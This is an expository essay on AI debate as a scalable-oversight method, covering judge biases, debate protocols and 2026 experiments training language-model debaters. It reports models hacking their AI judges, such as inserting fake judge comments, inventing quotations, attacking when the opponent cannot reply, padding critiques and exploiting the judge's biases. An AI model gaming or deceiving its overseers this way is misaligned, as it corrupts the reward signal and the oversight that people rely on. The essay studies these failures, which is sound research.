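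Suppose Alice argues that her drug blocks an enzyme, that blocking it reduces inflammation, and that less inflammation relieves pain. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole story has a 51% chance of being true. The claim "the drug relieves pain" must be at least as probable, since the drug could also work in some other way. Yet the full story may sound more convincing because it explains how the drug works.

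Breaking up the claim helps with this, as long as the judge assesses the steps one at a time and the rule combines them, because the judge then never has to rate the whole story. But Alice also writes the steps, and she can put as much detail as she likes into any of them.

### Lists that make a total look larger

Breaking a claim into parts can make another error worse. In *support theory*, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. A description that lists the event's parts tends to get a higher probability than one that doesn't. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) calls this *unpacking* effect one of the most notable findings on how people estimate complementary probabilities.

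The theory also predicts that if people judge three or more possibilities separately, and exactly one must be true, their estimates will add up to more than 100%. The election estimates fit this prediction. Two states can each go to either of two candidates, which makes four possible outcomes. Imannezhad and colleagues found that the sum of people's estimates for the four outcomes missed 100% by an average of 125 percentage points. A total can't fall more than 100 points short, so many of the totals must have been far too high. GPT-5's totals missed by about a tenth of a point.

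Models differ on these tests. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Jev and Qwen3.8-27B about texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 114% on average. Qwen's didn't show this pattern, but under one method of reading its probabilities, it rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs. Neither model showed the unpacking effect, which would have meant giving a higher probability to "it is A or B" than to "it is not C".

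If the judge does have this bias, Bob could benefit from listing explanations. The judge might say there is a 30% chance that something other than the drug explains the favourable studies. Bob then asks separately about unpublished failures, a flawed questionnaire, patients who dropped out and pressure from the company. If the judge gives each a 15% chance and treats them as separate explanations, the total is 60%.

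The 60% may be the better estimate, since the list could have reminded the judge of something important. But the judge can't tell how much of the increase comes from new information and how much from the listing itself. Alice can respond with her own list, and if the two totals come to more than 100%, the judge can scale them down. The scaled estimates still favour whoever divided their side into more parts.

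If the protocol lets only one debater, Alice, write the subclaims, her opponent can't respond with a list. Alice decides whether the judge sees one long story, four short possibilities or a single general claim. In training, she can try several versions and keep the one whose probability the judge overestimates most.

### Whether a rebuttal repairs the error

Debate relies on the opponent to point out such mistakes. Thompson and Schumann's second experiment comes close to testing this. They asked 73 students to advise a detective who thought a man was 10% likely to be a murderer. The detective then learned that the man shared the killer's blood type, which is found in one person in 100. The students read two arguments, one based on each fallacy, and revised the estimate after each. By Bayes' rule, the estimate should have risen to 92%.

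| | After the first argument | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution argued first | 42% | 29% |
| Defence argued first | 18% | 20% |

Only 22% of the students saw that both arguments were wrong, and 69% accepted the defence's. The order of the arguments also affected the result, probably because the students anchored on their own first answers. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) notes that intermediate evaluations and the order of evidence also influence legal professionals, including judges. Asking the judge for an opinion after each turn of a debate could have the same effect.

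Neither side in the experiment gave a correct argument, so the experiment doesn't show that correct rebuttals fail. A good debater could ask the students to imagine 1,000 suspects like this man. About 100 would be guilty, and all of them would match. Of the 900 who were innocent, 9 would match. So 100 of the 109 matching suspects are guilty, which gives the 92%.

There is some evidence that people can use the missing half of a likelihood ratio once somebody gives it to them. Thompson and Schumann describe experiments by Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff about a man who was either a professor or a business executive and belonged to the Bears Club. When asked what they would need to know to work out which he was, most people asked how many professors were Bears. Only half wanted to know how many executives were, although that matters just as much. But when people had both figures, most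 considered both and changed their opinion in the right direction. An opponent who supplies the missing figure may therefore help the judge.

But the opponent is rewarded for winning. Thompson and Schumann suggest that a lawyer who fears the prosecutor's fallacy "might do well to fight fallacy with fallacy", because the defence's bad argument was so persuasive. A debater trained on verdicts would have the same reason to use a bad argument. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in methods like debate, although the bias they discuss has more to do with what a judge already believes about the topic.

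### How bias can trap the estimator

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to give probabilities that are consistent with one another and with the judge's ruling, rather than persuade the judge. Charlie Steiner, a reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, imagined a judge swayed by pleasant-sounding claims and pointed out that such a bias can make Bob's task impossible. Bob could try to predict the judge's answers, but those answers may be inconsistent, and Alice writes the subclaims.

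The corrected rules show how much he could lose this way. Suppose Alice wrongly answers "yes" and splits that answer once into three subclaims that must all be true, so ρ = 3. An honest Alice with a right answer can count on 1/9 of a point. The dishonest Alice waits for Bob's opening estimate, then words all three subclaims either pleasantly, so that the judge would accept any of them, or unpleasantly, so that the judge would reject any of them.

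| Bob's opening estimate | Alice's points with pleasant wording | Alice's points with unpleasant wording |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1/3 | 0 |
| 50% | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| 100% | 1/9 | 4/9 |

In the top row, Bob correctly says 0%. If he predicts that the judge will accept all three pleasant subclaims, his patterns make the conclusion certain, and he loses 1/3 on the consistency check. If he stays consistent and says one of the three is false, he gives each subclaim a probability of 2/3. The judge accepts whichever one Alice picks, and Bob loses 1/3 on that ruling. His safest opening is 50%, but even then Alice gets 2/9, twice the reward guaranteed for a right answer. She could do the same with a right answer, so the score no longer gives her a reason to be right.

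Irving accepted that systematic bias can spoil the result even when people follow every branch of the argument, in which case it doesn't help that debate can reach the same result by following only one. He called this a big issue, and gave the example that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes. That bias is worrying because many organisations plan to use methods like debate to supervise AI systems doing safety research.

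### Letting the opponent overrule some answers

Irving hoped that a better protocol could tolerate some kinds of systematic error. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, measured under some distribution μ, but that nobody knows which questions those are.

In his protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to refute it. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when her argument would survive any set of errors within that limit. This requirement is similar to stability, except that it covers errors in the judge's answers, which ρ does not cover.

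Bob can't write down a rule that covers every possible question, so the protocol saves a copy of him, called Cliff, before the debate starts. When a question comes up, the debaters ask Cliff whether to mark it, then reset him to his saved state so that he always applies the same rule. They also give him random questions from μ to check that he doesn't mark too many. Irving saw a problem with this, because Cliff has to have thought through a great deal in advance, but he wasn't sure how to build up the rule gradually during the debate instead.

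The choice of μ matters even more. It could describe the questions people normally get, or the questions that trained debaters put to the judge. Suppose one everyday question in 200 is a detailed story of the kind that people overrate. A judge who gets all of these wrong and everything else right has an error rate of only 0.5%. But if Alice learns to ask only questions of that kind, every answer the judge gives in her debates will be wrong. Measuring errors on the debaters' questions avoids this problem, but then the assumption that the judge makes few errors may well be false.

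In the comments, Wei Dai asked how anyone could check ε by experiment when nobody has the right answers. Irving replied that a team of experts with plenty of time could sometimes provide better answers. Otherwise, developers might raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this bases ε on competitiveness rather than safety.

Another comment raised the opposite worry, that an honest Alice could hardly ever win. If the questions in μ cover every possible topic, only a tiny fraction of them bear on any one dispute. Bob could then mark every relevant question and stay below ε.

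### Defences that researchers have tested

Developers can often keep the harmful number away from the judge. In prover-estimator debate, the judge only has to rule on a leaf claim and needn't see Bob's estimates. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend removing irrelevant scores because instructions to ignore them had mixed results. On one grading task, warning GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores didn't reduce their effect, and asking it to reason step by step increased the effect by about half. But when GPT-4.1 labelled messages, a warning reduced how often a wrong label overturned a right answer, from 10% to 4%.

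Good evidence supports using frequency formats for problems that supply all the numbers, but the format alone doesn't guarantee a balanced judgment. The students who read "20,000 people" committed the prosecutor's fallacy less often and gave the match even less weight than the others did. They had a count of matching people but no count of guilty and innocent suspects. A judge needs both counts, as in the example with 1,000 suspects.

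When a question doesn't include the numbers needed to answer it, telling a model how to reason helps little. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a simple prompt on four models, using 100 real forecasting questions. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23 (lower is better).

| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
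|---|---|
| Think in frequencies | −0.014 |
| State the base rate first | −0.011 |
| Simulate a debate | −0.003 |
| Avoid anchoring | +0.001 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Only the last change was statistically significant after a correction for the number of prompts tested. The instruction to use Bayesian reasoning moved forecasts further from 50%, so the models may have become overconfident. The models were from 2024, and newer ones might follow the instruction better. Still, a judge who writes out Bayes' rule won't necessarily be more accurate.

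Asking a judge for several estimates doesn't reliably help either. Jhang had models give five weighted estimates instead of one, and errors rose in some tests and fell in others. Having the judge compare related claims looks more promising. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged a combined claim and its parts in a single request, they rated the combined claim 2 to 3 percentage points lower relative to one of its parts than when they judged each claim separately. In a debate, a single request could include Alice's detailed story, the plain version of her claim and the opposite of that claim.

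Developers can also run each debate twice, reversing the order of the figures the second time, and average the results to cancel part of an order effect. In Thompson and Schumann's experiment, however, averaging would have given about 25%, far below 92%, because both orders led to the same mistake. A large gap between the two results is perhaps more useful than their average, as a warning that the judge doesn't know how to weigh the evidence.

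The remaining option is to train the judge. Legal scholars have proposed teaching jurors to use aids based on Bayes' rule, but Thompson and Schumann didn't test whether this would help, and they describe the legal profession's reaction as hostile. General expertise is a poor substitute for training, since even doctors confused the two probabilities about tumours. Training would probably need many practice cases with known answers, including some written by debaters trying to mislead the judge.

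## What happens when models are trained to debate

A debater exploits a judge's errors only if training leads it to find them. In 2026, several groups trained language models on debates, or simulated such training, and measured how often this happened. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

### Prover-estimator debate with small models

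In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first attempt to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice defends an answer to a question, and Bob estimates the probabilities of her subclaims. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the judge, checking the last subclaim several times and taking a majority vote. Alice and Bob began as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters and is tiny by current standards.

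Training lasted up to 100 rounds. Bob learned after every round, with the Brier score as his penalty. Alice learned only after every fifth round so that Bob could adapt to her, as recommended in the theory.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's Brier score fluctuated, with only hints of improvement early on, and his accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far she had moved from the original model stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's first subclaim misrepresented her answer, and her next had little to do with the first. Bob put every probability near 50%, even though his prompt included the passage.

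Guan and Hou think the problems reinforced one another. Poor subclaims made the judge's rulings noisy, so Bob had no consistent signal to learn from, and Alice's rewards in turn didn't train her to find his mistakes. They conclude that training may never reach a game's equilibrium, even if the game rewards honesty there. They think the problem is structural and not only one of scale, but they list their small models and limited computing power among the likely causes.

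Guan and Hou's abstract goes further and describes agents that settle on strategies exploiting Bob's weaknesses, which is hard to reconcile with how little Alice changed. The results look more like a failure to learn the game than evidence of how skilled players behave. Guan and Hou describe two baselines, including ordinary debate, but report no results for either, so we can't tell whether another protocol would have worked better with the same models. They also don't report how accurate the final answers were.

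The rewards also differed from those that Brown-Cohen and colleagues specify. Guan and Hou scored Bob against true-or-false labels for the subclaims, which developers wouldn't have for the questions that need debate. They rewarded Alice partly for correct final answers, which also requires knowing those answers. Their rules don't include the protocol's consistency check on Bob's probabilities. They meant the majority vote to reflect the stability requirement, but stability depends on how the subclaims support the conclusion, which repeated checks of one leaf don't change.

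So the experiment doesn't test the theorem, and results from a model that can't judge a simple statement about a passage are weak evidence about models that can. The reading task itself doesn't prevent learning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models on ordinary debates about long texts, and judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. They found no such relationship for models trained to persuade a judge without an opponent.

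Rewards for good probabilities will probably do little in larger models, too, until Alice writes subclaims that bear on her answer. Guan and Hou suggest selecting coherent subclaims first, training Bob only on those until he is calibrated, and only then letting Alice and Bob play each other.

### Mathematics with a critic

Larger models have been trained on a simpler form of debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the rewards. The model plays both Alice, who writes a solution, and Bob, who writes a short critique, with a different prompt for each role. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right. If six votes favour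 her, for example, she gets 0.75 points and Bob gets 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, not in the debate training.

When Alice was trained without Bob, her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to hack the judge, most strikingly by inserting fake comments from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

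With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts went on tracking the truth for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the right answers, but that is only two percentage points, based on four runs with Bob and three without. Kenton and colleagues care more that the accuracy lasted, because developers who don't have the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

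Training did not make Bob an honest critic. His prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned points only when the judge rejected them. He conceded often early in training but rarely by the end. Some of his critiques identified real gaps in the reasoning, while others quibbled over whether the problem meant real or complex numbers.

The researchers also had to limit Bob's critiques to 50 to 150 words. Without a limit, he wrote at length and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that accuracy then collapsed. They compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They accept that he may lie, since developers keep only Alice's first answer after training, but they worry that the limit prevents him from explaining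 subtle flaws. It would be hard to explain in 150 words why thirty favourable-looking studies might prove little.

The quality of the judge mattered a great deal. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning step by step and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the damage, raising her accuracy nearly to the level she had reached with the normal judge and no reply.

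In another experiment, the researchers froze Alice and trained Bob using the right answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well, but he improved slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy. Either way, a debater that can identify the right answer can still have trouble convincing the judge of it, even in mathematics.

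Training runs with a fifth of the problems suggest that hacking also carries over between questions more easily than mathematical skill does. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge making the same exploitable errors on many questions, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If that holds for probability, a debater that learns to exploit a judge's base-rate neglect on medical questions could do the same on legal ones.

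### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment in which another team trained Qwen3-30B on an easier set of mathematics problems. With the weaker of the experiment's two judges, Llama 3.1 8B, debate made solutions more accurate than the judge's rewards alone did, though less accurate than training on the right answers. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In longer debates, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, even as the solutions improved.

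These results come from a single set of runs. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they think the team limited the length of its reasoning for this reason.

Training can improve answers even when verdicts get worse. Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on debate, notes that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive more reward on average than incorrect ones. This stops working when the judge's errors favour a particular wrong answer, as they would if the judge overrated the thirty drug studies.

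### Choosing the best of many attempts

Researchers at Arcadia Alignment studied these effects more cheaply, without training any model. For each question, they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and calculated which solutions would win if each side picked its best of several attempts. The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was the weaker Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions were programming problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and proofs in the formal language Lean.

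Without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the puzzles. On the programming problems, the judge's ratings rose while accuracy fell (judge hacking). Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on both the programming problems and the proofs. When the solver could also reply, accuracy rose further on the programming problems and puzzles but fell on the proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

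Picking the critic's most persuasive attempts made no measurable difference over using an ordinary critique. In preliminary training runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found signs that training the critic does matter, since a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic. The two findings may be compatible, because Alice can discover what a fixed critic always misses over a long training run, whereas picking from 50 existing solutions puts much less pressure on the critic. Arcadia Alignment's researchers also say they may have optimized the solver too little for a stronger critic to help.

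One example shows how a bad argument can go unnoticed when only the final answer is checked. The problem asks how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network, starting from the centre. For a star with two arms of length one, the proposed formula gives 6. After a weak critique that also gave 6, the judge put the chance that the solution was right at 59%. After a stronger critique that gave 4, the judge put it at zero. The correct number is 5, because the first move reaches one tip and getting from there to the other takes four more on average. The judge was therefore right to reject the formula, but did so because of a wrong calculation.

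### Making the judge answer first

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's scores can diverge from accuracy when there is no opponent. A small Qwen3 model answered grade-school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers and trained on the verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was much smaller, around 9 to 13 percentage points, when the model could reason at length and got most problems right.

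When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was given, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers instead of 71.9%. Asking it to recompute the answer without committing first did not help.

Zhou proves that a judge who answers independently, and accepts only answers that exactly match its own, accepts wrong answers no more often than it fails to solve those problems itself. So the method protects a judge who can solve the problems without the debater. A judge who doesn't know how often useless drugs get favourable results can still write down an estimate before hearing Alice's, which might reduce anchoring. But if the judge rejected every figure that differed from its guess, it couldn't learn the right figure from a better-informed debater.

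### Training on uncertain questions

The researchers chose mathematics, code, puzzles and reading questions because they could check the answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also used questions with checkable answers, testing debate on code and logic without training the debaters. Without such answers, nobody could have seen Alice's accuracy fall while her reward rose. But because the experiments used only questions of this kind, none of them tests whether debate teaches a model to weigh evidence well. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it substantially harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when there is no clear right answer.

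No published experiment seems to have trained debaters on forecasts, disputed scientific claims or other uncertain inferences. Researchers have trained models on uncertain questions, but without an opponent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) trained single forecasters on real events. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used rewards from another model that applied a rubric.

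Forecasting would be a natural place to start. Developers could reward debaters according to a judge's verdicts, keep the events' outcomes out of training, and later compare the debaters' probabilities with those outcomes. This would take more questions than a similar test in mathematics, because a single outcome can't show that 70% was a bad estimate.

When a dispute never resolves, success has to be measured some other way. For tasks without checkable answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. That works only if the stronger judge doesn't share the weaker one's errors. In Zhou's experiment, larger models and models from other families also accepted the wrong answers that the model's own judge had accepted. A panel of three judges from different families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three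 had to agree.

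## What expertise the judge needs

A judge who hears Alice and Bob argue about the thirty drug studies could reach the wrong verdict for several reasons. The judge may not know the subject, and so not know how often useless drugs get favourable results. The judge may know that figure but reason badly about probability, forgetting how few drugs work in the first place. Or the judge may not see how the parts of the argument depend on each other. If fifteen of the favourable studies used the same faulty patient register, a judge who doesn't notice will count them as fifteen independent pieces of evidence, even though they share the same error.

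People who have one of these skills often lack another. Van Treuren, one of the judges in the Rootclaim debate, knew microbiology laboratories well but called himself unskilled in Bayesian analysis. A statistician could combine the figures correctly but fail to notice that one of them is absurd for a heart drug.

### What each protocol asks for

| Protocol | What Bob needs | What the judge has to do |
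|---|---|---|
| Speeches followed by a verdict | Knowledge of the subject, and of what persuades the judge | Make the whole inference |
| Recursive debate as first proposed | Knowledge of which subclaim is false | Decide one leaf claim |
| Prover-estimator debate | Consistent probabilities that Alice can't predictably correct | Decide one leaf claim |
| Protocol of Li and colleagues | An understanding of which subclaims the outcome depends on | Decide one leaf claim |

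In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob only has to understand the argument's structure well enough to sample the subclaims that matter. He doesn't need to know which one is false. Structure also helps in prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare to code review. A reviewer who can't find a bug can often tell from a program's structure where bugs are likely, and ask for tests.

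The judge's job is harder than the last three rows suggest, because somebody still has to approve the rule that connects the subclaims to the claim. Li and colleagues assume that people can easily verify this rule, and they allow the protocol to reject a decomposition that is correct but hard to verify. But to approve the step from "most studies were favourable" to "the drug works", the judge needs to know the subject, understand probability and recognise how the argument is structured.

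Leaf claims can be hard to assess too, since the judge may see them without the rest of the argument. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their opinions of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdicts were unreliable.

Zhang and colleagues model a person who questions a single AI system about a claim and rejects the claim as soon as one check fails. They work out how the person's mistakes add up across checks. The person's reliability depends on expertise, effort and how demanding each check is, and fatigue limits the number of checks. As an invented example, suppose each check has a 50% chance of exposing a false claim, and the AI system answers every question adequately.

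| Checks carried out correctly | Number of checks | False claims accepted | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 5 | under 4% | 90% |
| 98% | 10 | under 0.2% | 82% |
| 90% | 5 | about 5% | 59% |

Extra checks protect against false claims but give true claims more chances to be rejected. The main drawback of a less expert checker is that it rejects more true claims, which in a debate would mean punishing honest debaters.

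The calculation requires knowing the chance that a check will expose a false claim. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a conference schedule has 50 requirements. If it violates at least one, checking a requirement at random finds a violation at least 2% of the time. But nobody knows the chance that checking a random detail of a drug trial would expose a bad estimate of the results that useless drugs produce.

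### Judges who lack facts

Most experiments with real judges have used questions on which the judge lacked facts. In the reading-comprehension studies of 2023 and 2024, the debaters quoted passages from a story that the judge couldn't read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that the benefit shrank when the judge could read the story too, so some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than assessing it better.

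*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about judges with strong opinions. The researchers screened 650 people and recruited 68 as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges first decided whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter the air less well than surgical masks. They then questioned either two opposed debaters or a single adviser who argued for a randomly assigned answer, and decided again. All the debaters and advisers were copies of GPT-4o. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific papers.

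| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by 7 points. The study's headline figure of 15.2% for mainstream judges compares their accuracy with debate to their accuracy with a single adviser, and about half of that difference is because the adviser made them less accurate. When the adviser argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges stuck to that answer only 39.5% of the time. Sceptical judges were about 5 points more accurate with debate than with the adviser, a difference that could be due to chance.

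The judges were also overconfident. Their Brier score after debate was 0.231, much better than the 0.335 after a single adviser but only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

Rahman and colleagues gave the AI systems relevant sources to cite, and the debaters' most common tactic was to present conflicting evidence. The judges were therefore learning facts as well as weighing them, and could have improved by learning what a paper had found, by deciding better between two papers, or both.

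Model judges did about as well as people on the same claims, with GPT-4o getting 69.8% right after debate. It got 78.5% right when its prompt described one of the human judges, including their age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and the debaters had the description too. The description adds no knowledge of virology, and the experiment doesn't show why accuracy rose. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with model judges, so their results for people are limited to COVID-19.

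*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar topics, such as mirror life. About half of its human judges started with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft never existed. Their accuracy on specific questions rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same sample.

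In the same study, prompts gave some model judges a false belief. After a debate, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with such a prompt rose from 4% to 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. The study's explanation is that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. The models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the models had less to learn than the people did. If this is right, the improvement in people's accuracy is weak evidence of how well they would weigh facts they already had.

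A judge's own knowledge can also make a method look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people who had longer conversations with the chatbot were right less often. The benefit may therefore have come partly from people answering the questions they knew and copying the chatbot on the rest, a strategy that stops working once the AI system can correctly answer every question the judge can.

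In one experiment, 192 people answered difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could talk to a chatbot that was right 75% of the time. They were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better by always copying its answers. Half of them first read arguments for both answers. This group did better on questions the chatbot got wrong, but not significantly better overall, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate.

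Recchia and colleagues also tested the participants' numeracy, which had a correlation of only 0.25 with accuracy and didn't predict accuracy in their fuller statistical models. This isn't strong evidence against training judges in probability, because being good with numbers doesn't give someone knowledge of contract law.

### Judges who can see everything

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* avoids hidden facts by showing the judge the whole problem. A strong model writes a program or solves a visual puzzle, and a second copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. The weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. This setup is less adversarial than the debates described so far because the critic doesn't have to object.

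The researchers compared this with a version in which the first model defended its solution without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. Less capable judges tended to summarise the objections instead. A single criticism was as useful as a full exchange of rebuttals.

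*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, adds mathematics problems and reports improvements in five of eight combinations of models and subjects. One of the five is doubtful. On mathematics, the judge gpt-oss-20B scored 0.746 after a full debate and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate looks helpful there only because hearing the first model defend itself lowered the judge's score to 0.682.

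These judges also relied heavily on the critic. One Qwen judge had a recall (roughly, the share of cases it labels correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges were mostly accepting the critic's verdict without checking it, though part of the difference could be because critics make more mistakes on hard problems. A judge that doesn't check the critic needs hardly any expertise, but it can't catch the critic's mistakes.

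The judge could see everything in these tasks, but the tasks didn't involve weighing evidence, because one failed test proves that a program is wrong, however many other tests it passes. Alice and Bob have no single study that could settle their dispute.

### Weighing facts that nobody disputes

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied debates in which neither side had any facts to reveal. They used 145 questions without a right answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They first established which side each of four models favoured, and dropped any question on which a model changed its answer when they reworded it. The models then debated with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

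The debaters were more persuasive when they defended the side they favoured. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that went against the model's beliefs as better, especially for clarity and relevance. A judge who rewards clear writing could therefore reward insincere arguments. Debaters also tended to choose the judge's side after reading a description of a judge who disagreed with them.

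Claude 3.5 Haiku had to weigh agreed facts, but the questions have no right answers, so nobody can measure how well it did. It may have favored the debaters' sincere positions simply because they matched its own. The dilemmas are also about values, whereas Alice and Bob disagree about how strong some evidence is.

No published debate experiment seems to have given the debaters and the judge the same facts and then scored the judge on uncertain questions that were later resolved. The closest evidence comes from *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), a forecasting study without debate. The study took 150 open questions from prediction markets and, every two days, recorded what four search services returned for them. Once the outcomes were known, it had models forecast from these saved results, so every model read the same evidence.

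| Forecaster | Brier score with the evidence | Brier score without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.217 | 0.260 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.218 | 0.300 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.220 | 0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.244 | 0.279 |
| Market price | 0.176 | – |

Some of the models' errors plainly came from weighing evidence badly. One question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a particular week. Every model read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226. Three still gave a probability between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%.

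For forecasts that were much worse than the market's, Tao and colleagues attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information missing from the search results as to misreading. This ratio is rough because Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the forecasters, assigned the causes after learning the outcomes, and hindsight makes it easy to find a fact that would have helped.

The models slightly beat the market when the evidence pointed towards the actual outcome, but did worse than the market when the evidence was mixed or misleading, as it usually is in a dispute worth debating.

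Researchers could use the frozen evidence to test debate directly. A judge would forecast from the recorded results, listen to two debaters who may cite nothing else, and then forecast again. The debaters could point out something the judge had overlooked, but they couldn't improve the forecast by adding facts.

### Experts, forecasters and short training

Research on human forecasters suggests that subject knowledge alone doesn't make people good at weighing evidence. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock analysed more than 80,000 forecasts by 284 experts on politics and economics. Specialists were hardly more accurate on their own subjects than experts from other fields. Simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, were more accurate than both groups. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one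 big theory.

In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues report that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% over four years of tournaments. The training covered reference classes and how to update an estimate, among other things. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.22 to about 0.20, roughly half the distance between the better models in *ForecastGym* and the market. That is a good result for an hour of training, but it wouldn't be enough to correct a judge who is off by a factor of ten on how often useless drugs succeed.

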